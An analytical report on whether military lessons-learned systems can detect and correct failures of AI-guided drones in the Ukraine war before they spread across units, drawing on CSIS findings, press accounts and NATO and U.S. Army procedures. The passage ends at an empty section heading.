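# Whether battlefield lessons-learned systems can catch failures of autonomous weapons before they spread

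## Lessons-learned systems and autonomous weapons

A lessons-learned system is the people, procedures and databases a military uses to collect and analyse experience and share the results, so that units can learn from problems they have not faced themselves. The United States and NATO have both run such systems, with permanent staffs, for decades.

U.S. Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. AI-enabled drones are a wider class, in which software does part of the flying, target recognition or targeting, whether or not a person chooses the target. Unlike a soldier's error, a fault in that software is present in every drone running the same version. Unless an army finds and corrects it quickly, each unit that receives the drone will run into it separately. Armies use lessons-learned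 systems to spread this kind of knowledge, but built these mainly to improve how people and units perform, and it is unclear whether they can do the same for software.

### The lessons-learned cycle

The lessons-learned cycle has five steps. Someone records an observation, analysts work out its cause, the organisation shares the finding, someone changes a procedure or equipment, and someone checks whether the change worked. Armed forces name and order the steps differently. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the most senior US officers, list discovery, validation, resolution, evaluation and dissemination, while NATO begins with a collection plan and puts sharing last.

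*The NATO Lessons Learned Handbook* (2022), published by the Joint Analysis and Lessons Learned Centre (JALLC), NATO's lead body for lessons learned, gives an example adapted from a real report. At a meeting in an air headquarters, an observer notices that the staff have no tool or process for keeping a shared picture of cyber threats. The observer fills in a form with fields for the observation, a discussion, a conclusion and a recommendation. The observation must cover a single issue and briefly state the facts of what happened and how it differed from what people expected. The observation goes into an online portal, where the responsible headquarters approves or rejects it.

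In the next step, analysis, staff officers look for the root cause, propose a remedy and name a "Tasking Authority", the headquarters with the power to order that remedy. The specimen gives the lack of a tool and a process as the root cause. This does little more than restate the observation, which JALLC warns writers not to do. It does little harm here because it is easy to see why people without that tool and process would lack a shared picture. When a drone turns away from its target, the cause can be much harder to infer from the event.

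The Tasking Authority then approves the proposal or merely "notes" it. If it notes the proposal, the portal archives the entry and the process ends. If it approves, it assigns an "Action Body" to carry out the remedy, in this case to build and introduce the missing tool. Somebody then has to confirm that the original problem has gone away, which NATO calls validation. (The US Army uses the same word for a much earlier step, reviewing whether a submitted observation is accurate and relevant.) The result then goes out to everyone concerned, though JALLC encourages staff to share findings earlier if they make clear how far the work has progressed.

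Halfway through this sequence the observation becomes a lesson identified, which NATO defines as an observation with analysis, a root cause, a recommended remedy and a named Tasking Authority. A lesson learned is "an improved capability or increased performance" that results from carrying out the remedy. In the specimen, the form could be complete and signed while the air headquarters still lacked its tool.

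NATO's definition of a lesson learned requires the last step, validation, only "when necessary", and the glossary in the same handbook requires only that the remedy be approved and implemented. The stricter reading is more useful for weapons. Under it, a lesson is learned when behaviour or equipment has changed and someone has checked the change, so a software update that does not fix the fault does not count.

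JALLC also describes a shortened process for emergencies, when delay could endanger lives or help the enemy. Staff may act on the most likely cause and choose the remedy they expect to work best in the time available. They may also have several teams try different remedies at once. They must still confirm that the problem is gone, but full validation can wait, and the case goes back through the ordinary process once the emergency has passed. A dangerous drone fault in wartime would almost certainly call for this version. Its weak point is that staff may guess the wrong cause and send out a remedy for a different fault.

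### The after-action review

Much of what a unit learns from an action starts in conversation rather than on a form. In the after-action review, a structured discussion held soon after the action, the unit talks through what happened, why, and what to change. The U.S. Army's *The Leader's Guide to After-Action Reviews* (2013) divides the review into four parts. Participants first go over what was supposed to happen, usually from the written order. They then establish what actually happened, from as many points of view as possible. Next they decide what went well or badly, measured against the commander's intent and the Army's standard for the task. Finally, they settle how to do the task differently next time and who is responsible for the change.

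A formal review takes weeks of planning, a prepared site and training aids such as terrain models, while an informal one needs almost no preparation or equipment. In the guide's example, a squad leader gathers the soldiers just after they have destroyed an enemy observation post and walks through the fight, using pinecones to represent squad members. A platoon's review should take 30 to 45 minutes, and the whole platoon takes part. The Army insists that reviews should not become critiques, because a critique gives a single viewpoint and discourages candour, and soldiers remember better what they have worked out for themselves.

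This works well when the cause of a failure lies in something the participants did or saw. If the same squad reviews a drone strike, its members can establish that the pilot locked on to a vehicle and that the drone veered off and hit the ground, but none of them saw why the software lost the vehicle. The Army's list of fundamentals focuses on "Soldier, leader, and unit performance", so even in a good review the squad might reasonably but wrongly decide that the pilot had locked on too early, and practise locking on later.

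The Army has since issued a longer circular on the subject. According to the U.S. Army's *TMD publishes training circular to augment FM and ADP 7-0* (2025), it covers reviews in combat as well as in training, and the follow-up actions it describes include retraining, revising standing procedures and sharing lessons with others. A unit can do all of these itself, but it can seldom correct the model inside a drone, so it has to report software faults to people higher up who can.

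### The institutions

The US Army set up its best-known lessons-learned body, the Center for Army Lessons Learned (CALL), after the invasion of Grenada in 1983. According to CALL's *History of the Army's Lessons Learned System*, the operation showed that the services had no system for capturing combat lessons. The Army had a similar gap at its large training centre in the Mojave Desert. Wesley Clark, then a colonel, proposed a programme to gather lessons from operations, exercises and foreign armies and share them with leaders in the field. CALL opened in August 1985 (U.S. Army, *Center for Army Lessons Learned celebrates 25 years*) and later sent teams to places including Somalia and the Gulf. It published handbooks and bulletins and maintained the Army's part of the Joint Lessons Learned Information System (JLLIS), a database shared by the US services and open only to holders of a military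 access card.

The U.S. Army's *Army Lessons Learned Program* (2022), the regulation that governs the work, does not require commanders of brigades and smaller units to participate, although the Army staff can order particular units to report. Larger units must submit an after-action report within 90 days of returning from an operation or major exercise. The units not required to participate include the squads and platoons whose soldiers fly small drones.

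The Army inactivated CALL in 2026 and moved many of its staff and functions into a new Transformation Integration Directorate, according to Woode's *Combined Arms Command establishes Transformation Integration Directorate* (2026). The directorate's acting head, Paul Reese, said that it puts the "complete life cycle of observation, change and assessment" in one organisation, which directly addresses the gap between lessons identified and lessons learned. He also warned that the full results might take a year or two to appear. The Army is meanwhile testing an AI application, VICTOR, to search its stored lessons and doctrine. In *US Army Combined Arms Command advances AI-powered knowledge platform, VICTOR* (2026), the Army concedes that critical lessons often sit in disconnected data stores where soldiers do not find them.

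NATO's counterpart is JALLC, in Portugal, which published a history for its fifteenth year (JALLC, 2017). It runs the NATO Lessons Learned Portal, trains staff officers and analyses problems on request, but the power to order remedies stays with the commands. Since February 2025 NATO and Ukraine have also shared a centre, JATEC, in Bydgoszcz, Poland. According to JATEC's *One Year Later* (2026), the centre brings Ukrainian combat experience into the alliance's planning.

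### How autonomous today's drones are

*Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, draws on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officials and with Ukrainian and American manufacturers. It covers the situation up to about the end of 2024.

The least autonomous type is the piloted drone, which a pilot steers by live video from take-off to impact. These first-person-view (FPV) drones made up most of Ukraine's home-built fleet. They depend on a radio link and on the pilot's skill. The link is vulnerable to electronic warfare, which jams or deceives an enemy's radio links, navigation and sensors. CSIS put the success rate of strikes without autonomous navigation at around 10 to 20 percent.

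One step up is terminal guidance, in which the pilot still picks the target but software keeps the drone on it for the last stretch of flight, even if the link fails. CSIS reported that this kind of autonomous navigation raised the success rate to around 70 to 80 percent, though Ukrainian forces expected a hit within a "reasonable radius" of the target rather than on an exact point. Some drones add automatic target recognition, in which software finds and labels objects such as vehicles in the video. Its range had grown from 300 metres to an average of one kilometre in combat, and to two kilometres in good conditions.

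The highest level of autonomy is a weapon that finds, selects and attacks a target alone, which is what Directive 3000.09 means by an autonomous weapon. CSIS found none in use on the battlefield in Ukraine, where people still made the decision to engage. Even the December 2024 attack near the village of Lyptsi, which Ukrainian forces carried out with ground robots and drones and no infantry, relied on remote human operators. Drones with any degree of AI were still a small minority that year. Ukraine began buying 10,000 of them, equal to about half a percent of the nearly two million drones of all kinds that its industry built. These findings describe 2024, and the Ukrainian military wanted more autonomy wherever it proved effective.

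Two cautions apply to the scale. Ukraine has no legal definition of an autonomous weapon, and CSIS noted that Ukrainian sources often use "autonomous" for any unmanned system, so the word may mean very little in a news report. The line between terminal guidance and full autonomy is also less clear in practice. If the link is lost and the software then starts tracking a vehicle beside the one the pilot chose, no person chose what the drone hits, but the drone is still not an autonomous weapon by the official definition.

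### Why a shared fault is different

If a squad leader misreads a map, that does not cause other squads to misread it, and a warning may be all the correction they need. A shared fault is present in every copy of a weapon that runs the same software or model, so it will reappear in any unit that meets the same conditions, however well trained its pilots are. A warning helps less in this case because the pilots cannot remove the fault. They can only avoid the conditions that trigger it, if those are known, or stop using the drone.

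Weapons could share faults before they had software, through a bad batch of ammunition for example, but a software fault can spread further without anyone noticing the connection. CSIS found Ukrainian firms selling autonomy as separate modules, small chips with the software already installed and sometimes a camera, which fit small FPV drones, long-range strike drones and gun turrets on ground robots. The same error could therefore appear in very different weapons, used by units that have no reason to compare their experiences. New crews also learn to use the autonomous functions in half an hour to a day, which helps the drones spread quickly but probably leaves many pilots with little sense of what normal behaviour looks like.

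Some features of autonomous weapons can make shared faults easier to catch and contain. Ukrainian companies train small models on small datasets, and different companies train different ones, so a single fault need not reach the whole front. Small models are also quick to retrain, and a corrected version can be copied as easily as a faulty one. Where every copy is the same, a single well-documented failure is evidence about all of them. Under the Army's regulation, which was written for a different kind of problem, a trend requires at least three validated observations from multiple sources. Waiting for a third report of a shared fault means letting the failure repeat.

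### What counts as catching a failure

Failures of AI-enabled drones are either safety failures, which endanger people who should not be hit, such as civilians or the drone's own side, or performance failures, which only make the weapon miss or not work. Most of the difficulties CSIS listed were performance failures. Sensors malfunctioned in harsh weather, and software struggled to track fast-moving or camouflaged targets. The same fault can cause both kinds of failure. Software that loses a moving truck in falling snow may send the drone into an empty field or into the next truck on the road, which could belong to civilians or the drone's own side.

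Crews usually notice performance failures, but a single miss attracts little attention because, by CSIS's figures, two or three strikes in ten fail even with autonomous navigation. Safety failures matter far more and may be harder to notice, because a crew that has lost its video link may never learn what the drone struck.

In this report, a lessons-learned system catches a failure if people notice the fault, explain it and correct it before most of the units that received the faulty equipment have used it in action. Suppose 100 units receive drones with a faulty module. A working fix that reaches them after 30 have flown the drones in action catches the failure, but one that arrives after 70 have done so does not, however good the analysis. The halfway mark is a convention, and it is lenient for safety failures, where a single repetition can kill the wrong people.

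## How AI-guided drones have failed in Ukraine

Most public knowledge of AI-guided drone failures in Ukraine comes from pilots, commanders and manufacturers talking to journalists, along with some combat video and a little wreckage. Neither army appears to publish figures on how its guidance software fails. The available accounts are enough to identify the main failure modes and a plausible technical cause for most of them, but they give almost no idea of how often each one occurs. Nearly all the accounts concern terminal guidance.

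### How a lock works

*The Dawn of the A.I. Drone* (The New York Times, 2025) describes a test of terminal guidance that its reporter watched in western Ukraine. The pilot flew an unarmed drone carrying Underdog, a guidance module from the Ukrainian company NORDA Dynamics, until its camera showed a black SUV less than a mile away. He moved a cursor over the SUV, selected "pixel lock" and took his hands off the controls. The drone dived at the moving SUV on its own, and he took back control just before impact. For half an hour, the driver could not evade the drone by turning. Conditions were easy, though, with daylight, low speeds, a clear line of sight and only one vehicle to follow.

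In the simplest version of this technique, the software stores the patch of the picture under the cursor, searches each new video frame for the best match, and steers to keep that match in the centre. It does not check whether the patch shows a truck. More advanced modules add a neural network that recognises vehicles or people, so that the software can find the target again after its appearance has changed.

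### Losing the target

A simple lock holds only while the target looks much as it did when the pilot selected it. When a truck drives from sunlight into shade, its pixels change brightness. Trees hide part of the truck and surround it with other dark shapes. Yaroslav Azhnyuk described this weakness in The Kyiv Independent's *AI drones in Ukraine*. His company, The Fourth Law, sells AI modules for about $70, and he said its software avoids the problem by recognising the target instead of a set of pixels.

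Users describe the same problem. "Michael", commander of the Typhoon drone unit in Ukraine's National Guard, tested AI guidance a couple of times and found that the target had to stand out clearly from its background. Summer was especially difficult. His account appears in *Forbes*, Euromaidan Press' digest of an article by the technology journalist David Hambling. The digest adds that the software struggles to track soldiers in woodland.

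Distance makes this worse, because most FPV drones carry cheap, low-resolution cameras. One Ukrainian manufacturer said in May 2025 that these cameras could not recognise a target at 500 metres, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025). At that distance, a camera with a 90-degree view takes in a strip 1,000 metres wide. If its picture is 640 pixels across, a six-metre vehicle covers only about four pixels, which leaves the software very little to match.

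AI-guided drones also struggle with moving targets. A pilot in Ukraine's 110th Mechanized Brigade said the AI targeting his unit had tested did not cope well with a vehicle driving over uneven ground, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine's AI drones have 18 months to outpace Russia*. Such a vehicle keeps changing its angle to the camera, and the processor needs time for each frame. A truck at 54 kilometres an hour covers three metres in a fifth of a second, so a drone steering by a picture that old can pass behind it.

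### Locking on to the wrong object

Tracking software can also switch its lock to an object the pilot never chose. It follows a target by searching each new video frame for the best match to a stored image, and in a cluttered scene that match may be a neighbouring object. Many trackers update this image as the drone approaches, because the target grows in the picture, so after one wrong match the software looks for the wrong object in every later frame. If the video link has failed by then, the crew cannot call off the attack.

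Heorhii Volkov, who commands a drone unit in the 13th Khartiia Brigade, told Euromaidan Press that trees could cause errors in recognition software, which sometimes mistook puddles with a metallic sheen for vehicles. He found the software most useful when a target was already burning and clearly visible.

A recognition model gives each object a score, and the software treats the object as a target if the score passes a threshold that the developers set. Lowering the threshold makes the software mistake more puddles for targets, while raising it makes the software miss more real tanks. Reducing both errors takes better training data or better cameras. An officer of Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces said in Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer* that in Ukrainian tests, AI-assisted drones regularly missed targets that sharp-eyed pilots could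 see. The drones missed them even though the developers had trained the model on footage of Russian tanks in fields.

Kateryna Bondar, who wrote the CSIS paper on Ukraine's autonomous drones, told The Kyiv Independent that their software could distinguish a tank from a person but could not reliably distinguish a Russian soldier from a Ukrainian one, or a soldier from a civilian. She attributed much of this to the available training footage, most of which came from cheap analogue cameras. The limitation matters for terminal guidance when a lock slips from one person to another, and it would affect every attack by a weapon that selects its own human targets.

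### Decoys and disguise

Ukrainian decoys, such as fake HIMARS rocket launchers and anti-aircraft radars, have routinely fooled Russian drone operators, and machine-vision software has proved even easier to fool, according to Breaking Defense's *The revolution that wasn't*. A person may wonder why a radar stands alone in a field with no tracks leading to it, but a recognition model uses only the shapes and textures in the image.

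CSIS reported the opposite, that AI software helps counter decoys and camouflage that deceive the human eye. Both findings could be right at different times. A model can learn small differences between a real launcher and a particular fake, including some a tired pilot would miss, but it loses that advantage once the enemy changes the fake. CSIS concluded that recognition models need continuous updates with new battlefield data to stay accurate.

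An army can also disguise the real target. After Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's drone attack on Russian air bases in June 2025, the Russians repainted aircraft and put tyres on them to make them match stored images less closely, Kateryna Stepanenko of the Institute for the Study of War told Euromaidan Press. Apparently no one has published a measurement of how well this worked. If it did work, the Russians had found a way to deliberately trigger a fault that the drones share.

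### Models used outside their training conditions

A recognition model becomes less accurate when the camera supplies pictures unlike those in its training set, a problem that engineers call distribution shift. Bondar explained in Breaking Defense's *Trained on classified battlefield data, AI multiplies effectiveness of Ukraine's drones* that Ukrainian developers often build their training sets for one sector of the front and one type of drone. Reconnaissance drones film from higher up and farther away than the FPV drones that carry out most strikes, so footage from one may not suit a model for the other. The type of camera also affects accuracy.

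This specialisation is part of why small, cheap models work at all, but it also creates a risk when units move. A brigade that moves from a static, dug-in sector to one where small groups of infantry cross open ground may take the wrong model with it. The module would look the same and the lock would switch on as usual, so the crew would probably notice the mismatch only after a run of misses.

The evidence on seasons is weaker than the evidence on shadows and trees. Michael had trouble in the field in summer, but the idea that snow could confuse a model trained on too little winter footage is only a warning. No public test appears to compare one model across seasons.

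Ukraine first used AI-guided drones on a large scale in March 2024, but by June interest among units had collapsed. According to Viktor Sakharchuk, chief executive of the guidance company Twist Robotics, another firm had sold cheap do-it-yourself kits without training, and units configured them badly. Soldiers concluded that guidance did not work. Sakharchuk was describing a competitor, so his account of the cause calls for some caution, but a former chairman of Ukraine's Artificial Intelligence Committee also told Euromaidan Press that AI targeting often failed in unusual cases.

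### Navigation under jamming

Jamming is the main reason for putting guidance software on small drones, but it can still defeat them before the software takes over. According to the Institute for the Study of War, the head of a Ukrainian drone manufacturer said in 2024 that the Russians had placed their jammers along the front line instead of next to the targets, so crews struggled to keep contact with their drones from launch. Terminal guidance in the drones that CSIS studied covered only the last 100 to 1,000 metres, so if the link fails when the drone is three kilometres from its target, the pilot cannot lock on.

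Once an AI-guided drone has locked onto its target, jamming matters much less. Near the occupied village of Borysivka, Russian jammers stopped two ordinary drones on their way to a warehouse. A third drone, a Bumblebee with terminal guidance, lost its signal during the dive and still hit the building. The New York Times could not establish whether the strike harmed any Russian soldiers, and the crew saw the impact only because another drone was filming.

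On longer flights, where jamming also blocks satellite navigation, some drones compare the ground below with stored images of the terrain. Anything that obscures the camera's view can then cause a navigation error. During a test in western Ukraine, light rain blurred the camera of a strike drone called the D4 and sent it off course for some 20 minutes. The operators did not intervene, and the drone eventually corrected its course and reached the target, a civilian car. Accounts of jamming that cut a drone's link are easy to find, but there seems to be no confirmed public case of jamming that led guidance software to the wrong target.

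### The Lancet

The Lancet-3 is a Russian drone that dives on its target and explodes. Its makers advertised it as able to identify and attack targets autonomously, and Russia began using it with machine vision in the second half of 2023. From that autumn, videos of operators' screens often showed a box that moved with the target and a notice reading "target locked". Such a display requires some object recognition, but it does not show whether the software was steering the drone or only marking the target for the operator. Stacie Pettyjohn of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, wrote in early February 2024 that the advertised abilities were unverified.

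Footage from late January 2024 showed a Lancet lock on to an armoured vehicle, turn away at the last moment and hit a pile of debris, according to the Institute for the Study of War. The cause is not public. The lock may have slipped to nearby clutter, or the drone may have steered wrongly after the software lost the vehicle.

On 14 February Hambling pointed out in Forbes that the box and the notice had been missing from Lancet videos for about two weeks. He inferred that Russia had introduced the software too early and then recalled it. Pettyjohn, Sam Bendett of the research organisation CNA, and Alexander Kott, a former chief scientist of the US Army Research Laboratory, all told Breaking Defense they thought this was probable. Kott added that he had seen no independent confirmation and doubted that any could exist.

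Their agreement is not fully independent evidence, since they were assessing Hambling's reading of the same videos, and Bendett had already spoken to him for his article. Russian sources also chose which videos to publish and might have edited the clips or changed the screen display. Two weeks is also a short period. The January footage does make a withdrawal more likely, because it shows a fault serious enough to justify one.

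Around the start of 2025, Hambling reported that the lock-on problems "now seem to have been solved" and that the function featured in about a third of Lancet attacks, according to Euromaidan Press. The Lancet is the closest the public record has to a complete case of an army fielding faulty guidance software, withdrawing it and bringing it back. But the evidence for both the withdrawal and the return comes mostly from one journalist's reading of combat videos, and nobody outside Russia knows what the engineers changed. The one-third figure is also hard to interpret, since crews may distrust the function, use it only against some targets, or fly many Lancets that lack it.

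### Hit rates

Almost every published hit rate comes from someone with a stake in it. This includes the best-known figures, Bondar's CSIS estimate that autonomous navigation raises the success rate from 10–20 to 70–80 percent. She also estimated that crews often needed one or two such drones per target instead of eight or nine. Her paper is independent of any single company, but its interviewees were largely officials who wanted more autonomy and manufacturers who sell it.

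Azhnyuk claimed a rise from 20 to 80 percent, based on preliminary results from one brigade that used his modules. dev.ua's *The founder of miltech startup TheFourthLaw said the company's autonomy module increases* reports a smaller gain, with Azhnyuk saying that the module made FPV drones two to three times as effective. The two claims may refer to different versions or units.

Published claims may also measure hit rates differently. Hambling reported that jamming brings down at least half of FPV drones before they reach a target. Suppose a brigade launches 100 AI-guided drones, loses 50 on the way, and hits with 40 of the 50 that get close enough to lock on. Its hit rate is 80 percent if it counts only the drones that got close enough to lock on, and 40 percent if it counts every launch. If another brigade's ordinary drones hit 20 times in 100 launches, the first brigade could claim either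 a fourfold or a twofold improvement. It is rarely clear which count a published claim uses.

People who fly the drones are less impressed. Michael disputed that the makers' 80 percent figure was an advantage, because a skilled pilot with well-configured equipment could match it. A captain in the Khartiia brigade and other technicians told The New York Times that AI-enhanced weapons tended to be brittle and less accurate than weapons under skilled human control. Both accounts compare AI with skilled humans, so AI guidance could still help the many pilots who are not highly skilled.

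Max Makarchuk, head of AI at Brave1, the Ukrainian government's defence-technology accelerator, said that the percentage of drones hitting their targets was constantly decreasing. He was speaking of drones in general and arguing for more autonomy, which Brave1 promotes. If accurate, his remark shows that countermeasures such as jamming are working against the fleet as a whole, not that AI guidance is getting worse.

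Successful strikes using AI guidance rose tenfold between January and September 2026, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine (*Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones*). The ministry did not publish the number of attempts, and if attempts also rose tenfold, the hit rate did not change. Ukraine does not appear to have published a combat hit rate for AI-guided drones in 2026.

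The best recent evidence is a trial that the ministry and Brave1 held before September 2026. LB.ua's *Brave1 explains how it tests drone auto-targeting on moving ground targets* (2026) describes it as the first on such a scale under a single scenario. Each drone had to fly two kilometres, lock on to a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away and hit it without the pilot touching the controls, according to Шподарева's *Дрони з ШІ самі знаходять і знищують цілі* (2026). Each manufacturer had up to three attempts and needed two hits. Six of the seven manufacturers passed, and the ministry recommended their products for purchase.

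This is a real advance on 2025, when a manufacturer still described both 500 metres and moving targets as beyond such drones. But three attempts are too few to measure reliability well. A module that hits with probability *p* on each independent attempt passes with probability *p*²(3 − 2*p*), so one that hits 80 percent of the time would pass about nine times in ten, and one that hits half the time would pass half the time. If all seven modules had been that poor, six or more would have passed in only about 6 percent of such trials, so the group probably hits more than half the time. The published scenario contained no decoys, bystanders or jamming, and armed forces already use more than 70 types of AI-based targeting system, far more than took part.

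### Civilian harm

The best-documented civilian deaths date from 6 July 2026, when a small Russian Molniya drone exploded near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia and killed a 19-year-old student and two men. Ukrainian commanders, drone experts and the forensic team that examined the wreckage told Kramer (2026, *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*) that operators had programmed the drone to fly to that station, and that near the end its software selected the exact target, most likely propane tanks. The drone then hit a wall. *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (The Insider, 2026) reports that it had failed to get round a building beside the station.

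Several pieces of evidence suggest that the drones were autonomous. They had cameras but no antennas for contacting an operator, and the group of about six that included the fatal drone transmitted no radio signals. Investigators found Nvidia minicomputers in the wreckage and could read the unencrypted contents of one, including terrain images and code that showed which objects the software had learned to recognise. Nvidia confirmed the type of computer from photographs, but these showed two other drones, and the New York Times did not show wreckage from the drone that killed the three people, as Meduza's *NYT* (2026) pointed out. For that drone, readers have to rely on Ukrainian officials and investigators. Ukraine is a party to the war, but their account fits the physical evidence from the rest of the group.

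It is less clear that a software failure caused the deaths. Local air defence officials said Russia had been aiming these test drones at civilian objects such as fuel pumps and propane tanks. From Russia's point of view, the software failed because the drone missed its target. If it had worked, the drone might have set off propane tanks at a petrol station and killed as many people or more. The human choice of target put civilians in danger, and the navigation error only affected which civilians were killed.

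Bondar called this the first documented case of civilian deaths from a Russian drone with such a system, but earlier cases may have gone undocumented. By May 2025, a Ukrainian electronic warfare expert was already describing Russian drones that selected targets without an operator's approval. Russia was reportedly launching 30 to 50 of them a day, or roughly a thousand a month, and there is little public information about what they hit.

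The Ukrainian side also has unresolved cases. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) reports that in June 2026 a Ukrainian manufacturer confirmed a test near Bakhmut two years earlier in which ten quadcopters, told to destroy everything they encountered, killed two Russian soldiers. If the claim is true, Ukraine used fully autonomous weapons in combat at least once during the period for which CSIS found none. Such an instruction would not have spared a civilian or a Ukrainian scout. Ukraine has since tested self-targeting systems in Crimea, and Meduza knew of no reported deaths from those tests.

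In August 2026 the governor of Russia's Krasnodar region said that Ukrainian "drone debris" had killed six people and wounded 40 in a small Black Sea town, according to PBS's *Russia blasts Zaporizhzhia with glide bombs while Ukrainian drones kill 9* (2026). This does not show whether air defences had brought the drone down, whether it had gone off course, or whether it had any AI guidance.

### Fratricide

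English- and Ukrainian-language reporting appears to contain no documented case of AI guidance software causing a drone to kill or wound people on its own side, though Russian-language sources may contain some. The possibility is still a concern. Lyuba Shipovich, who heads the Ukrainian organisation Dignitas, said that units generally avoided AI targeting near the front line and used it mainly for strikes 40 to 120 kilometres away, where there is less risk of friendly fire.

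A harmless moment in the NORDA test shows how such an accident could begin. The pilot turned the drone towards the van he was sitting in, and the cursor briefly marked it as a possible target for pixel lock. He laughed and steered away. The simple tracking method cannot distinguish the pilot's van from any other vehicle, so the safeguard was the pilot, who had a working video link and was not under fire.

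The caution Shipovich described may have kept the number of accidents low. But by the end of 2025, NORDA alone had supplied more than 50,000 modules to front-line units, and crews were using them within sight of their own infantry.

### Why few documented cases do not mean few failures

The lack of documented cases is not reassuring, because many failures are never recorded, and those that are still need someone outside the unit to identify software as the cause. Euromaidan Press' *Russian drone tracked moving car on Kharkiv road and killed man* reports that observers took the precision of a Molniya strike on a moving car in Kharkiv region as a sign that a person was steering. That was a reasonable guess, but Ukrainian modules can now hit moving vehicles on their own, so accuracy is becoming a poor guide to who or what was in control. Published videos are also a poor sample because makers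 and armies choose them to show hits, so a lock that slips to the wrong person is among the least likely events to appear.

The lack of publicly known cases is weak evidence that the software is safe. Suppose crews use 50,000 modules once each, and in one attack in a thousand the lock ends on someone who should not be hit. There would be 50 such strikes. If each has a one in a hundred chance of becoming publicly known as a software failure, the chance that none is known is about 61 percent. If the software were ten times safer, there would be five such strikes, and the chance that none is known would be 95 percent. Outsiders probably couldn't tell the two situations apart. Only the number of modules comes from the war, and the other figures are assumptions.

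The result depends heavily on the chance that a failure becomes known. If one in ten did, the chance that 50 wrongful strikes all stayed hidden would be less than 1 percent, and an empty record would be strong evidence that the software was safe. Investigators in Zaporizhzhia had unusually good conditions. The drones fell in a city under Ukrainian control, some of them failed to explode, and the computer was unencrypted. Even so, the details took seven weeks to reach the public.

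## What gets recorded when a drone fails

Investigators could examine the Russian drones in Zaporizhzhia because some fell intact and Ukraine controlled the city. Crews at the front can rarely examine their own failed drones, which usually blow up or come down on enemy-held ground. Anyone trying to explain a failure therefore has to rely on what the crew saw before the flight ended and what it wrote down afterwards.

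### One failed sortie, from launch to report

Suppose a Ukrainian crew sends an FPV drone with terminal guidance at a truck behind the Russian line, while a second drone watches from above. The pilot locks on, the truck drives under some trees, the software loses it, and the drone hits the ground 40 metres away.

For each flight, the crew enters the drone type, launch point, route and task in Mission Control, Ukraine's digital log of drone missions, according to Livingstone's *Ukraine seeks god mode with new control app for drone war* (2026). During the flight, the drone sends live video to the pilot's goggles. If the crew records this video, the recording is the best available evidence of how the software behaved, because some modules draw their own markings on the picture. In a module that CSIS saw demonstrated, a red square appears around the target when the pilot hands over control. An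 engineer could replay the recording and find the moment when the square slid off the target. VGI-9, a widely used targeting system, also displays the strength of the radio signal and how far it stands above the noise, which helps show whether jamming played a part.

A drone's video usually cuts out before it shows the full outcome. In a successful strike, there is a flash and the screen turns to fuzz, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025). The picture can cut out earlier on a low approach, because hills, buildings and trees block the signal to a pilot up to 10 kilometres away, according to Jajcay's *I Fought in Ukraine and Here's Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck* (2025), a former Slovak officer's account of six months on a Ukrainian FPV team.

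The second drone's video shows where the first one fell and what was nearby, but not which object the software was tracking. In the example, it would show a drone hitting a field beside some trees, which could also have been caused by a pilot's mistake, a gust of wind or a jammer.

The guidance module had the most useful information, since its computer processed every frame. But it sits a few centimetres from an explosive charge, which would probably destroy any log when it detonated. Manufacturers rarely say publicly whether their modules keep one. Breaking Defense reported that developers encrypt their algorithms so that the Russians cannot copy them. A crew that recovered its drone would therefore probably need the manufacturer's help to read a log.

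Finally, the crew logs the result. "Missed" would be an accurate entry, but nobody reading it would learn about the trees.

How much evidence survives depends on how the flight ends:

| Evidence | Drone explodes with its link working | Jamming brings the drone down before lock-on | Drone flies on after its link fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot's video | Nearly the whole flight | Everything up to the loss of signal | Nothing after the loss of signal |
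| Second drone's video | The impact and its surroundings | Often nothing, if the second drone is watching the target | The only view of what the drone hit |
| Data in the guidance module | Destroyed | May survive, but usually out of the crew's reach | Usually destroyed or out of reach |
| Crew's log entry | Can describe the whole flight | Can describe the flight up to the loss of signal | A guess about the ending, unless a second drone filmed it |

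Jajcay's own tally of his team's sorties shows how much a careful crew can record. About 43 percent hit the intended target and exploded. Enemy jamming brought down 31 percent, and in about 10 percent the drone hit but the warhead did not go off. Unannounced jamming by the Ukrainian side accounted for about 3 percent, and interference from other drones for at least another 3. The remaining tenth or so failed for other reasons, such as dead batteries and pilots flying into trees. The tally excludes missions the team turned down because of weather, technical problems or interference. Including them cuts the success rate to between 20 and 30 percent.

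His team flew its drones by hand, so a crew could see or reasonably infer most of these causes. Terminal guidance adds one the crew cannot see, which is the lock slipping off the target. A crew using the same categories would probably have to record that as a miss or, if the video had cut out, as a loss to jamming.

### Why more autonomy can leave less evidence

A jammer disrupts a radio link at the receiver. The drone receives the pilot's commands and sends back video, generally on separate links, so a jammer beside the target can block the commands while the video still reaches the crew. The crew can then watch a drone that has locked on to its target finish the attack on its own. But a hill between the drone and the pilot cuts both links, and a jammer that reaches the pilot's receiver cuts the video.

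Crews need terminal guidance most on these flights, so they tend to depend on the software when they can see least. A drone without guidance usually crashes soon after it loses its link, close to where the video stopped. A guided drone can continue for up to a kilometre, which takes a minute at 60 kilometres an hour, and may strike something that was never in the video. VGI-9 also has a cruise mode that holds the drone's height, speed and direction while it crosses a jammed area. If the drone never regains contact, the crew knows little more than the direction it was heading.

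After a miss under manual control, a commander can also ask the pilot what went wrong, but a pilot who handed control to the software can only describe what appeared on the screen.

Drones that need no operator can leave the side that launched them with almost no record of what happened. The people who launched the Russian drones at Zaporizhzhia had no link to them, and could learn the outcome only from other reconnaissance or from Ukrainian reports. Ukraine got the wreckage, which was the best evidence of how the software had performed.

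What gets recorded depends partly on the drone's design. CSIS reported that the module maker The Fourth Law was testing a system in which the software drops a bomb and the pilot then flies the drone home. A drone that returns can bring its data with it. For single-use drones, developers could have the module send a short description of what it is tracking until the link drops. That would preserve evidence if its lock on the target slipped before then, but not afterward.

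### What Ukraine collects

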